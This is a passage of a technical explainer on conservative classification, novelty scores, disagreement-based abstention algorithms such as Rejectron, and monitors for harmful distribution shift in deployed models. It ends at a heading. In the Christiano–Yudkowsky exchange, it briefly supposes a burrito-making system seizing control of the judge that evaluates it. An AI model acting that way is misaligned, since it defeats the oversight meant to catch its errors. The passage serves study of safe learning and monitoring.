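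Sometimes an unusual plan is the better one. Nanomachinery, for instance, might have fewer side effects than any other way of making the burrito. Arbital suggests the system could then flag the unusual step and ask the user to check it. This is less restrictive than forbidding every unfamiliar step, but the user has to understand the nanomachinery well enough to judge it. Arbital also warns that a powerful optimizer may find a dangerous case that still counts as conservative.

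### Three ways to measure novelty

Most novelty scores for neural networks use the network's features, a list of numbers $z$ that the second-to-last layer computes from an input. The last layer turns these features into a score, called a logit, for each label.

If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training example, the nearest-neighbour score is

$$d_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

The Mahalanobis distance compares the new features with the average of each class, $\mu_c$, and takes into account how widely the training features vary in each direction:

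$$M(z) = \min_c \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula measures the distance along each feature in standard deviations and combines these distances with Pythagoras's theorem.

A density score estimates how common features like these were in training. One way is to fit a bell curve to each class and add them up, weighting each by the share $\pi_c$ of training examples in that class:

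$$\hat p(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_c, \Sigma).$$

A low density means high novelty.

The maximum softmax probability, by contrast, measures confidence about the label. It converts the logits $\ell_c$ into probabilities and takes the largest:

$$\max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Suppose a network reduces each tank picture to two features. Four training pictures of Soviet tanks have the features (2, 0.5), (2, 1.5), (6, 0.5) and (6, 1.5). Their average is (4, 1), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Four pictures of American tanks mirror them around an average of (−4, 1). The logits are $z_1$ for Soviet and $-z_1$ for American, so the classifier ignores the second feature. Three new pictures get these scores:

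| Features | Nearest-neighbour distance ($k=1$) | Mahalanobis distance | Estimated density | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | 2.06 | 2.00 | 0.0108 | over 99.99% |
| (6, 2.5) | 1.00 | 3.16 | 0.0005 | over 99.99% |
| (0, 1) | 2.06 | 2.00 | 0.0215 | 50% |

The picture at (6, 2.5) is 1 unit from a training example, so it looks the most familiar of the three by nearest-neighbour distance. But it is one standard deviation above the Soviet average on the first feature and three above on the second, which gives a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.16$. If the classes are bell-shaped, about 95% of ordinary pictures score below 2.45, so a cut-off there would refuse this picture and accept the other two. A nearest-neighbour cut-off of 1.5 would do the reverse.

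The classifier gives (6, 2.5) the same confidence as the training picture at (6, 1.5), because the first feature is the same. It would give (6, 100) the same confidence too. Its confidence is low only at (0, 1), which is halfway between the classes and has the highest estimated density of the three.

Allowing for how the features vary can make a large difference in practice. When Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 harmless texts with 2,000 toxic ones, ordinary distance from the average harmless text separated them with an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance raised this to 0.944. But if the features of a class formed a ring, Mahalanobis distance would give an input at the empty centre a perfect score of 0, even though no training example was near it. A nearest-neighbour score would avoid this error because it measures distance to individual training examples.

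Density can also mislead when there are many features. If 1,024 independent features each follow a standard bell curve, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every example lies about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$ units away. An input at the exact centre would pass any density test while resembling none of the examples. Ganguly and colleagues found this kind of hollow shell in the features of harmless text. T3 therefore computes how each prompt relates to its neighbours, for example whether it falls within the usual spacing between safe examples, and estimates the density of those results instead of the raw features.

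### What each score can and cannot see

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, explain why confidence misses some unfamiliar inputs. The logit for a label is the product of the features and a list of weights $w$, so it depends only on how far the features extend in the direction of $w$. For the predicted label, they split the features into a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$z = z_\parallel + z_\perp, \qquad z_\parallel = \frac{z \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

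In the tank example, $w$ is (1, 0) for Soviet, so (6, 2.5) splits into (6, 0) and (0, 2.5). The Soviet logit depends only on the 6.

Yang and colleagues found that $z_\perp$, the part that does not affect this logit, tends to point in a common direction among familiar pictures of the same class, and does so less among unfamiliar pictures that the network assigns to that class. Their method, CORE, estimates the usual direction from as few as 13 training images per class and measures how closely a new input matches it. It puts this measure on the same scale as a confidence score called energy, $\log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}$, and adds the two, so either a poor match or low confidence can make an input look unfamiliar.

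They tested CORE and 16 other scores on five combinations of network and training set, each with eight collections of unfamiliar images:

| Score | What it can miss | Average AUROC | Lowest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | unfamiliar inputs with a confident label | 0.792 | 0.744 |
| Energy | the same | 0.806 | 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbour | inputs near a "hub", a training example that is close to unusually many others | 0.727 | 0.448 |
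| Mahalanobis | inputs in directions where the covariance estimate is poor | 0.745 | 0.636 |
| CORE | inputs whose $z_\perp$ happens to point the usual way | 0.849 | 0.808 |

The two plain distance scores did worse on average than maximum softmax probability, even though they measure something closer to novelty. Part of the reason is that the nearest-neighbour score of 0.448 came from comparing inputs with only 1% of the training images. Using all of them raised it to 0.778. A version of the Mahalanobis score that first rescales every feature vector to the same length averaged 0.836. These results are therefore evidence against particular measures more than against measuring novelty.

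CORE can miss an input whose $z_\perp$ is too long but points in a familiar direction. In the tank example, it gives (6, 2.5) a perfect match because $z_\perp$ points the same way there as it does for the average Soviet tank. Direction is much more informative in a real network, which has hundreds or thousands of features. The two parts of the score come from perpendicular parts of the features, which can still vary together. The correlation between the scores was 0.30 and 0.40 in the two cases Yang and colleagues plot, although they argue that perpendicularity makes the two parts fail almost independently.

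### A heavy penalty on false positives

Readers of the Arbital page questioned whether conservatism was a new idea at all. One asked if it just meant a simple classifier that avoids false positives. The reply was that every classifier tries to avoid them, and that the difficulty lies in training data that are ambiguous in ways the designer doesn't know about. Another reader proposed a formula to minimise:

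$$100(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{FPR} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{FNR} + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity}.$$

FPR and FNR are the rates of false positives and false negatives, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on simplicity.

The formula falls short in the number example. All four rules classify the seven labelled numbers correctly, so both error rates are zero and the rules differ only in complexity. The formula therefore picks "all odd numbers", and raising the penalty from 100 to a million would not change that. A heavier penalty helps only if the training data include negative examples that expose the mistake, such as 101. *Open-Category Classification* suggests also penalising the share of all possible inputs that a classifier assigns to its known classes. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, that share is 50% for the odd numbers and 9% for the odd numbers from 3 to 19, so this penalty favours the narrower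 rule without any further negative examples. A penalty on complexity keeps the classifier from memorising the training set.

Another commenter pointed to adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on examples that fool it. Taylor and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because people may find such strange examples hard to label, and other examples can still fool networks trained on many of them.

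The reader who proposed the formula also suggested that any real difference must come from detecting ambiguity, as in KWIK learning. This fits the number example, since the four rules disagree about 101. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest that a conservative concept could consist of the unambiguously positive cases.

Paul Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky. He had little hope that a system would extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as intended. If the designer instead has a process that can judge burritos, and the system is rewarded when that process approves, the system has a reason to stick to things that are definitely burritos. It can learn to be conservative without any special method.

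Yudkowsky replied that generalising cautiously from a few burritos looked much easier than building a judge that could recognise every poison. The system might also seize control of the judge, or use a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about. Christiano thought the judge probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the system making the burritos. If the judge checked 1% of them, it could spend 50 times as much computation on each as the system did and increase total computation by only half. But he called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach. Conservatism matters most without a reliable judge, because the system then has only its examples to go on.

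## Where the two rules meet, and one algorithm built both ways

A conservative learner that has only examples must decide how narrow to make its concept. Under Taylor and colleagues' idea of keeping only the unambiguously positive cases, it would accept an input only if every hypothesis consistent with the data labels it positive. A learner that already tracks disagreement among hypotheses would then need no separate method for being conservative.

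The hypotheses determine how narrow the concept is. In the number example, one of the four rules accepts only 3, 5, 13 and 19, so those four numbers are the only unambiguous positives. Without that rule, the unambiguous positives are the seven primes from 3 to 19. Without the prime rule as well, they are the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19. The designer still has to choose which rules to include, though not which one is right, and a single very narrow rule can make the concept useless.

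In a 2018 post, *Ambiguity Detection*, Alex Turner approached the problem as one of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Developers can't simply train a classifier to recognise an "unknown" class, because unknown things have nothing in common except that the classifier hasn't been trained on them. Turner proposes penalising the classifier, as in the number example, for the share of all possible inputs it assigns to known classes. If new training examples fall outside the boundary, the penalty for errors grows until the boundary expands to include them.

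The share is hard to measure. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are about $10^{30}$ possible black-and-white pictures, and random samples would nearly all be noise. Turner considered measuring the share on the compressed descriptions that a neural network learns, but this assumes that the network describes unfamiliar inputs as well as it describes familiar ones. The post suggests a trial on very small input spaces but reports no results. It also mistakenly criticizes KWIK learning for assuming that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. KWIK allows an adversary to choose the inputs.

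Turner likens the proposal to version space learning, but the proposal gives the learner one tight boundary instead of a set of hypotheses. The learner would therefore probably refuse the desert tank without checking whether any plausible rule gives it a different label. Two extreme choices of $H$ show more precisely how disagreement and novelty are related.

### If every function counts

Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, and $H$ contains every way of labelling them as positive or negative. For any input $x$ outside the training set, each function in $H$ that fits the training data has a twin that differs only in its label for $x$. The twin fits the training data too, so exactly half of these functions label $x$ positive. Vidal's *Unbiased Learner* uses this result to show that a learner with no restrictions on its hypotheses can't generalise beyond its examples.

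Ambiguity-based deferral then refuses everything outside the training set, which makes it the strictest possible novelty rule. It refuses a sunlit Soviet tank that differs from a training image in one background feature, just as it refuses a tractor.

### If only gradual functions count

Now suppose each hypothesis gives every input a number, and the sign of the number is the label. The function must equal $y_i = +1$ on positive training inputs and $y_i = -1$ on negative ones, and it may change by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

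$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\, d(x, x').$$

Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026), in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, restate a classical theorem that every such function lies between two extreme ones:

$$\text{lowest}(x) = \max_i\,\{y_i - L\,d(x,x_i)\}, \qquad \text{highest}(x) = \min_i\,\{y_i + L\,d(x,x_i)\}.$$

The lowest and highest functions also satisfy the conditions, so all the functions are positive at $x$ exactly when the lowest one is. A negative training input contributes $-1 - L\,d(x,x_i)$ to the maximum, which is never positive. The lowest function is therefore positive only if some positive training input has $1 - L\,d(x,x_i) > 0$, which means it is closer to $x$ than $1/L$. By the same argument, all the functions are negative exactly when a negative training input is closer than $1/L$. No $x$ can be that close to both a positive and a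 negative training input, because the limit on slope requires training inputs with opposite labels to be at least $2/L$ apart.

The learner thus gives the label of the nearest training input if that input is closer than $1/L$, and otherwise defers. This is a nearest-neighbour novelty rule, derived entirely from disagreement between hypotheses.

For example, suppose 0 is a positive training input, 4 is a negative one, and $L = 1/2$, so the radius is 2. At 1, both extremes equal 0.5, so every function classifies it as positive. At 7, the lower extreme is −2.5 and the upper extreme is 0.5, so the functions disagree. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) adds that the function halfway between the extremes classifies every input as its nearest neighbour would, even where the full set of functions disagrees.

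The training data limit how large the radius can be. If $L$ is too small, no function with slope at most $L$ can rise from −1 to +1 between the two closest training inputs with opposite labels. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) uses the smallest $L$ that works, 2 divided by the distance between those inputs, which makes the radius half that distance.

For the tank classifier, this limit means the learner would defer on practically every new image. Among the 250,000 pairs of one Soviet and one American training image, the closest pair differs in about 29 features, so the radius is at most half that, about 14.5. An ordinary new image differs from its nearest training image in about 34 features. The radius can't be raised to 36, the cut-off used earlier, because no function flat enough for that radius fits the labels.

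The result depends on the distance measure. If type and brightness count fully but each background feature counts only one hundredth as much, the closest opposite pair is about 2.27 apart and the largest possible radius is about 1.13.

| Input | Distance, all features equal | Decision (radius 14.5) | Distance, background at 1/100 | Decision (radius 1.13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sun | about 34 | defers | about 0.34 | answers, correctly |
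| US tank, sun | about 34 | defers | about 1.33 | defers |
| Soviet tank, sun, desert | about 51 | defers | about 0.51 | answers, correctly |
| Sunlit tractor | about 57 | defers | about 0.57 | answers, wrongly |

With the second measure, a pure distance rule makes the same four decisions as a learner that considers only "type" and "brightness", including the mistake on the tractor. The assumption that background doesn't matter now comes from the weights instead of the choice of two hypotheses.

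Any novelty rule that accepts all the training inputs can also be turned into a disagreement rule. Let $h$ be any classifier that fits the training data, and let $H$ contain $h$ and a second hypothesis that matches $h$ except where the novelty rule refuses, where it gives the opposite label. Both fit the training data, and they disagree exactly on the refused inputs. The "familiar" rule for tanks was a hypothesis of this kind.

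The two positions differ on which hypotheses should count. A learner that refuses to label the desert tank is still counting some rule under which deserts change the label. The 1,000 training images can't exclude such rules, because none of them shows a desert, so a learner that answers must have excluded them on other grounds.

### Arbitrary test inputs and a few errors

Deferring at every disagreement can be too strict. In an example with straight lines and two curved arcs, it meant refusing almost every new point, even though the test and training points came from the same distribution.

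*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) gives the condition under which refusals are sure to become rare on random inputs. The set of hypotheses must have a finite "star number", which is the size of the largest group of inputs for which some hypothesis has a separate rival for each input, where the rival disagrees with the hypothesis on that input and on no other in the group. Intervals on a line have no finite star number, because if the hypothesis is "nothing is positive", a very short interval can single out any one input in a group of any size.

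*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the demand for zero errors. Training inputs come from a distribution $P$ and test inputs from a distribution $Q$, which may be completely different, but the same correct rule $f$ in $H$ labels both. Examples include a lung-scan classifier trained before COVID-19 and spammers who alter explicit images to get past a filter.

The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled ones from $Q$. It outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which to use it, and refuses everything else. Two numbers measure its performance:

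$$\mathrm{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S], \qquad \mathrm{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)].$$

A PQ learner keeps $\mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{err}_Q$ below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every $P$, $Q$ and $f$ in $H$. This limits errors on the test distribution $Q$ but refusals on the training distribution $P$, because no learner can guarantee few refusals on $Q$, which may have nothing in common with $P$. Limiting $\mathrm{rej}_P$ still stops the learner from avoiding errors by refusing everything.

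The learner must be able to refuse, because if every training input were the same, it couldn't know the labels of any others. It also needs to see the unlabelled test inputs, because nearly every classifier gets some input wrong, and an adversary who finds one can submit it over and over. Each copy may look ordinary, so a rule that judges inputs one at a time can't catch the attack, but thousands of near-copies in one test set are suspicious.

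The requirement suits systems that work in batches or can check their answers later. A filter for offensive images might run the procedure once a day and flag the images it should have refused.

### Rejectron on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues call their algorithm Rejectron. It works as follows:

1. Train $h$ on the labelled examples. Start by accepting every input.
2. Among the hypotheses that agree with $h$ on all the training inputs, find the one that differs from $h$ on the most accepted test inputs.
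3. If it differs on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test set, refuse every input on which the two differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ on whatever is still accepted.

For an example run, suppose each hypothesis is an interval on a line, with numbers inside the interval labeled positive and the rest negative. The interval may be empty. The training inputs are 0, 10, 20, ..., 90, all labeled negative, and $h$ labels everything negative. The ten test inputs are 3, 14, 41, 42, 43, 44, 45, 67, 68 and 95, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

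A rival interval must fit into a gap between training inputs, or beyond the last one. The interval from 41 to 45 differs from $h$ on five of the ten test inputs. This share of 0.5 is more than 0.2, so Rejectron refuses the numbers from 41 to 45. The best remaining rival covers 67 and 68, a share of exactly 0.2, so Rejectron stops and answers "negative" on the other five inputs. At worst, the true interval contains 67 and 68, and those two answers are wrong.

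The strict disagreement rule would refuse all ten, because a small enough interval could contain any one of them. Rejectron also defers because of disagreement, but only if a single rival hypothesis disagrees with $h$ on many test inputs.

The limit on errors has a short proof. The correct rule fits the training data, so it is among the possible rivals in every round. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the tests Rejectron still accepted, it would have found a rival above the threshold and continued.

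Showing that Rejectron refuses few inputs from $P$ takes slightly more argument. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the tests, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and a short list of hypotheses describes the region of refused inputs. Rejectron never refuses a training input, so this region contains none of the $n$ training inputs. A region that has such a simple description and contains none of them probably contains little of $P$.

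Balancing the two arguments gives an upper limit on each kind of failure. For a set of hypotheses with VC dimension $d$, it is

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

This version of the guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows $h$ and the algorithm and can replace any of the test examples. For intervals, $d = 2$. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon^*$ is 7.6% for 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, and 0.9% for a million of each.

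Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, while the error of ordinary learning without shift shrinks like $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of hypotheses, no PQ learner can improve on $\sqrt{d/n}$ by more than a constant factor, however many unlabelled test examples it sees.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid this limit by instead measuring a total loss, in which each refusal counts as a fixed $\alpha$ and each error as 1. Their learner chooses which inputs to refuse so as to minimise its worst-case total loss, given that any hypothesis consistent with the data could be correct. If the test and training distributions are the same, the expected loss per input is at most $2d\log_2(3n)/n$, which is 0.6% for intervals and 10,000 examples.

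### The same algorithm without labels

URejectron, the second algorithm in *Beyond Perturbations*, decides what to refuse without using labels. It searches for any two hypotheses that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, rather than comparing other hypotheses with a trained $h$. It refuses the test inputs on which the two disagree, then repeats the search. Developers can train the classifier separately, and the classifier may have more than two classes.

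On the line, URejectron can pair the interval from 41 to 45 with the interval from 67 to 68. The two intervals agree on all ten training inputs, since neither contains any, and disagree on seven test inputs, which URejectron refuses. No pair disagrees on more than two of the remaining three test inputs, so the algorithm stops.

If we change the labels of 40 and 50 to positive, every interval consistent with the data must contain everything from 40 to 50 and exclude 30 and 60. The labels of all ten test points are then certain, so Rejectron answers them all. URejectron doesn't use labels, so it refuses the same seven as before.

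| Training labels | Rejectron refuses | URejectron refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All ten negative | 41 to 45 | 41 to 45, 67 and 68 |
| 40 and 50 positive, the rest negative | nothing | 41 to 45, 67 and 68 |

URejectron is a kind of novelty rule, since it compares only training and test inputs. But it can't be reduced to a per-input distance score. The number 41 is only 1 away from a training input, while 14, which URejectron accepts, is 4 away. 41 is suspicious because so many other test inputs fall into the same gap.

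Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups of test inputs and classifiers that divide a plane by a straight line. Both algorithms refuse the first group, which lies very far from the training data, where the labels are unpredictable. Both also refuse the second, a dense cluster close to negative training examples, because a line that fits the training data could still put the whole cluster on the positive side. Only URejectron refuses the third group. No line that fits the labels disagrees with $h$ on enough of that group for Rejectron to refuse it, but two lines that need not fit the labels can classify it differently.

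URejectron and Rejectron have the same upper limits on errors and on refusals of training-like inputs. URejectron's extra refusals therefore fall mainly on inputs that are rare in training, like the desert tank, where the labels may already determine the answer.

### A test on handwritten letters

The experiments used 56,000 handwritten lower-case letters for training, 7,000 each of *a, d, e, h, l, n, r* and *t*. Half of each of the two test sets consisted of new lower-case letters. The rest of the first set were capitals. For the rest of the second, Goldwasser and colleagues found one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with one pixel changed imperceptibly.

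They used the simplest form of URejectron, a single round in which a classifier learns to tell training inputs from test inputs. With a suitable threshold, it refused few ordinary letters and left few errors on either test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to refuse from the training distribution alone, did very well on the capitals, with an error rate of 0.8%. On the set with repeated mistakes, the reported rate was 77%. (Ordinary letters made up half of that set, so a figure this high can only describe the altered ones.)

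The experiment confirms that unlabelled tests help against repetition. It doesn't compare the two algorithms, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't run Rejectron. They also counted refusing a capital letter as a success, although a capital *A* still has a correct label among the eight.

### How many refusals a shift can cause

Although no learner can promise few refusals on $Q$, the number does have a limit that depends on how far $Q$ is from $P$:

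$$\mathrm{rej}_Q \le \mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is 0 if $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An input from $Q$ can be drawn by drawing one from $P$ and then replacing it with probability $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Even if the learner refuses every replacement, it refuses no more than the formula allows.

After the army's move, half of the images showed combinations that never occur in training, so the total variation distance was 0.5. The learner with two hypotheses deferred on exactly that half, the most the formula allows. If every new image showed a desert, the distance would be 1 and the formula would allow the learner to refuse everything. But the same learner would refuse none of the sunlit Soviet tanks, because "type" and "brightness" agree about them. A large shift makes many refusals possible, but the hypotheses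 determine how many occur.

A second bound covers inputs that have become more common but are not new. An input is familiar if it is at most $\Lambda$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. The share of test inputs that are familiar but refused is at most $\Lambda \cdot \mathrm{rej}_P$. For example, if $\Lambda = 3$ and 1% of training inputs are refused, this share is at most 3%.

### Making it fast, and tolerating small shifts

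Rejectron finds each rival by building an artificial data set and choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on it. The data set contains each training input $n+1$ times with $h$'s label, and each accepted test input once with the opposite label. Finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for very simple sets of hypotheses, so the guarantee doesn't come with a fast algorithm.

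*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that a weaker tool is enough: a learner that only has to avoid false positives. Its Slice-and-Dice algorithm separates the inputs that $h$ labels positive from those it labels negative, then trains classifiers within each part to pick out inputs that clearly come from the test set.

A four-point example shows why the split is necessary. The hypotheses are lines through the origin of a plane. The training inputs are two opposite points, $u$ and $-u$, and the test set adds another opposite pair, $v$ and $-v$. The learner should refuse the new pair, because the labels of $u$ and $-u$ don't determine theirs. But every line through the origin puts $v$ and $-v$ on opposite sides, so none can separate the new pair from the old one. After the split, each part contains only one point from each pair, and a line through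 the origin can separate them.

Kalai and Kanade show a limit on how easy PQ learning can become. A fast PQ learner for rules like "the troublemaker is present and the peacemaker is absent", with any number of conditions, would also give a fast ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which join several such rules with "or". Finding such a learner is a famous open problem.

Researchers have made more progress by assuming that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, while still allowing any test distribution. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) look for a polynomial whose square is much larger on average over the test inputs than over the training distribution. They remove the region where the polynomial is most extreme, then repeat. For several basic kinds of classifier, including those with straight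 boundaries, this gave the first PQ learners whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features.

They also improved a coarser method, in which the learner accepts or refuses the whole test set. Earlier algorithms of this kind could refuse a test set because of a tiny shift. Theirs accept it if the total variation distance is at most a small multiple of the permitted error.

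Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that, without assumptions about the training distribution, a fast algorithm for judging a whole test set would give a fast algorithm for judging each input. Learning straight boundaries is therefore hard in both cases. But they also show that a learner can do it efficiently, whatever the distributions, if it may ask for the labels of training inputs of its choice before it sees the tests.

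Earlier polynomial filters compared only the inputs. The most recent filter, from *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026), uses the classifier's labels again. It makes the comparison separately for inputs that the classifier labels positive and those it labels negative, much as Slice-and-Dice does. For DNF formulas with uniformly random training inputs, this cut the running time from exponential in roughly the square root of the formula's size to slightly more than polynomial.

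*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) adapts Rejectron to monitor deployed models, and Goel and colleagues' *Learning When to Stop* adapts it to handle sequences of actions.

The guarantees weaken quickly if no hypothesis is perfect. Suppose the best one mislabels 1% of training examples and 1% of test examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can always keep errors and refusals together below about 3.5%, even with unlimited data. Their guarantee for Rejectron is much looser, allowing errors on up to 30% of test examples and refusals on up to 57% of examples from the training distribution. By making assumptions about the training inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues can limit refusals to 20% and errors to about 11%.

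## Unfamiliar inputs on which every hypothesis agrees

A novelty rule refuses the picture of the desert tank because it is unfamiliar. But a learner that considers only the hypotheses "type" and "brightness" labels the tank Soviet, because both hypotheses still give that answer.

Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless in this way. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* describes a small network trained to read handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees. The network was almost equally accurate at every tested angle from −5 to 85 degrees, though most of these angles were new to it. Refusing inputs at the new angles would have gained nothing. Accuracy fell at more extreme angles, so refusing some of those inputs would have helped.

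Agreement is poor evidence that a prediction is right if all the hypotheses leave out the same possibility. Suppose a trial tests a drug at every whole dose from 0 to 10 milligrams, and patients improve at 4 milligrams and above. If every hypothesis has the form "the drug helps above a certain dose", all those that fit the trial predict that 50 milligrams will help. They are all wrong if the drug is poisonous above 30. A broader set of hypotheses leaves out fewer possibilities but causes more needless deferrals. Adding hypotheses with an upper limit would make the learner defer at 50 milligrams, but also at 11 milligrams, where the drug still works.

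### Shifts that harm a model and shifts that don't

Engineers who monitor deployed models face the same problem with whole streams of inputs. A hospital may replace its scanners or start treating older patients, and the correct labels may arrive months later or never. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) treats such a shift as harmful if the model's error rate is higher on the new inputs than on the training distribution. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) allows small increases in error and counts only excessive ones as harmful. Under either definition, a monitor should not raise an alarm about a harmless shift, however strange the inputs look.

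Without labels, a monitor can't count errors, so Detectron, the 2022 method that adapts Rejectron, measures how easily a rival classifier can disagree with the deployed one. The rival starts as a copy of the deployed model, or as another model of the same kind, and is trained to keep classifying the training data correctly while giving different answers on a new batch. With a batch of 50, each disagreement counts 1/51 as much as one correct training example, so disagreeing on all 50 inputs doesn't outweigh a single training error. Detectron trains up to five rivals in sequence, each to disagree on the inputs where all the earlier ones agreed with the deployed model. It then measures the share of the batch on which at least one rival disagrees.

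A large neural network can eventually learn to disagree on any input, including familiar ones. Detectron therefore stops training a rival early if its accuracy on familiar data drops too far. It also repeats the procedure on 100 familiar batches, and raises an alarm only if the new batch produces more disagreement than at least 95% of them.

### Detecting harm without the training data

Detectron needs the training data and further training every time it checks a batch. Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M to avoid both. It works in three steps:

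1. **Train.** The designers train a network whose last layer gives a bell curve of possible scores for each label instead of a single score. The model's ordinary answer is the label with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** They draw $m$ familiar inputs that the network didn't train on. D3M samples 5,000 alternative sets of answers to these inputs and records the largest share of answers on which any set differs from the model. It does this for 1,000 such batches.
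3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same number for $m$ new inputs and raises an alarm if it falls in the top $\alpha$ of the calibration results.

If $\bar y_i$ is the model's answer to input $i$ and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the answer in the $k$-th sampled set, the number is

$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\}.$$

For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, batches contain 50 inputs, and the top tenth of the calibration results starts at 15 differing answers. A new batch then triggers an alarm if any of its 5,000 sets differs from the model on at least 15 inputs.

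These sets are only a rough substitute for data-consistent hypotheses. Because only the last layer varies, the samples would otherwise mostly agree with the model, so D3M draws each answer at random from the sampled probabilities. As with the fair coin, a patient whose odds are even under every hypothesis would then produce "disagreement" half the time.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to be harmful. One model learned to diagnose heart disease using data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and was then applied to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. Another learned to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and was then applied to CIFAR-10.1, a later collection meant to resemble them. The third learned to find cancer in tissue slides from three hospitals in Camelyon17 and was then applied to slides from another hospital. In the Detectron experiments, accuracy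 fell from 87% to 77% on the photographs and from 93% to 81% on the slides.

The table gives the percentage of batches that triggered an alarm, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs.

| Detector | Heart disease (10 / 50) | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 50) | Camelyon17 (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 11 / 66 | 5 / 4 | 16 / 89 |
| Classifier that tells old inputs from new | 15 / 98 | 3 / 4 | 11 / 59 |
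| Deep-kernel comparison of old and new inputs | 9 / 27 | 24 / 5 | 42 / 69 |
| Detectron (disagreement) | 24 / 82 | 37 / 83 | 97 / 96 |
| D3M | 38 / 69 | 40 / 74 | 89 / 99 |

The comparison favours D3M because its false-alarm limit was 10%, while the figures for the other methods, published by Detectron's designers, are for a 5% rate. Nguyen and colleagues also kept training new copies until ten met the 10% limit, and left out the rest. D3M's detection rate varied widely on small batches, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50 heart patients. With 200 inputs per batch, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifted batches in all three tests.

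CIFAR-10.1 provides the clearest evidence for using disagreement. The model's accuracy was ten points lower on the new photographs, but with batches of 50, the three detectors that look for any shift raised alarms about as often as they would on familiar data. However, the table can't show whether a detector ignores harmless novelty, because all three shifts were harmful and a detector that reacted to every change would have scored perfectly.

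Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy over the following years, so the shift in the data was harmless. With a 5% target for false alarms, D3M raised few and the other detectors raised more. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing numbers of patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger group. Performance fell clearly, and every method detected the change. The paper plots the alarm rates for both tests but doesn't give the numbers.

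*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) separates harm from novelty more directly, for pretrained models that make predictions from tables. In an artificial problem with two features, the researchers either rotated the boundary between the classes, which harms the model, or slid the inputs along the boundary, which doesn't. They matched the two changes in size. Their monitor, CALD, raised no alarm for small harmless slides but did for larger ones. On real data, it was the only detector they compared that caught harmful shifts on most datasets and raised no alarm for harmless ones on most. It still gave false alarms on five datasets for at least one of the two models tested. The researchers regard this as a realistic limit for a monitor that has access to features but not labels.

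### What D3M's guarantee covers

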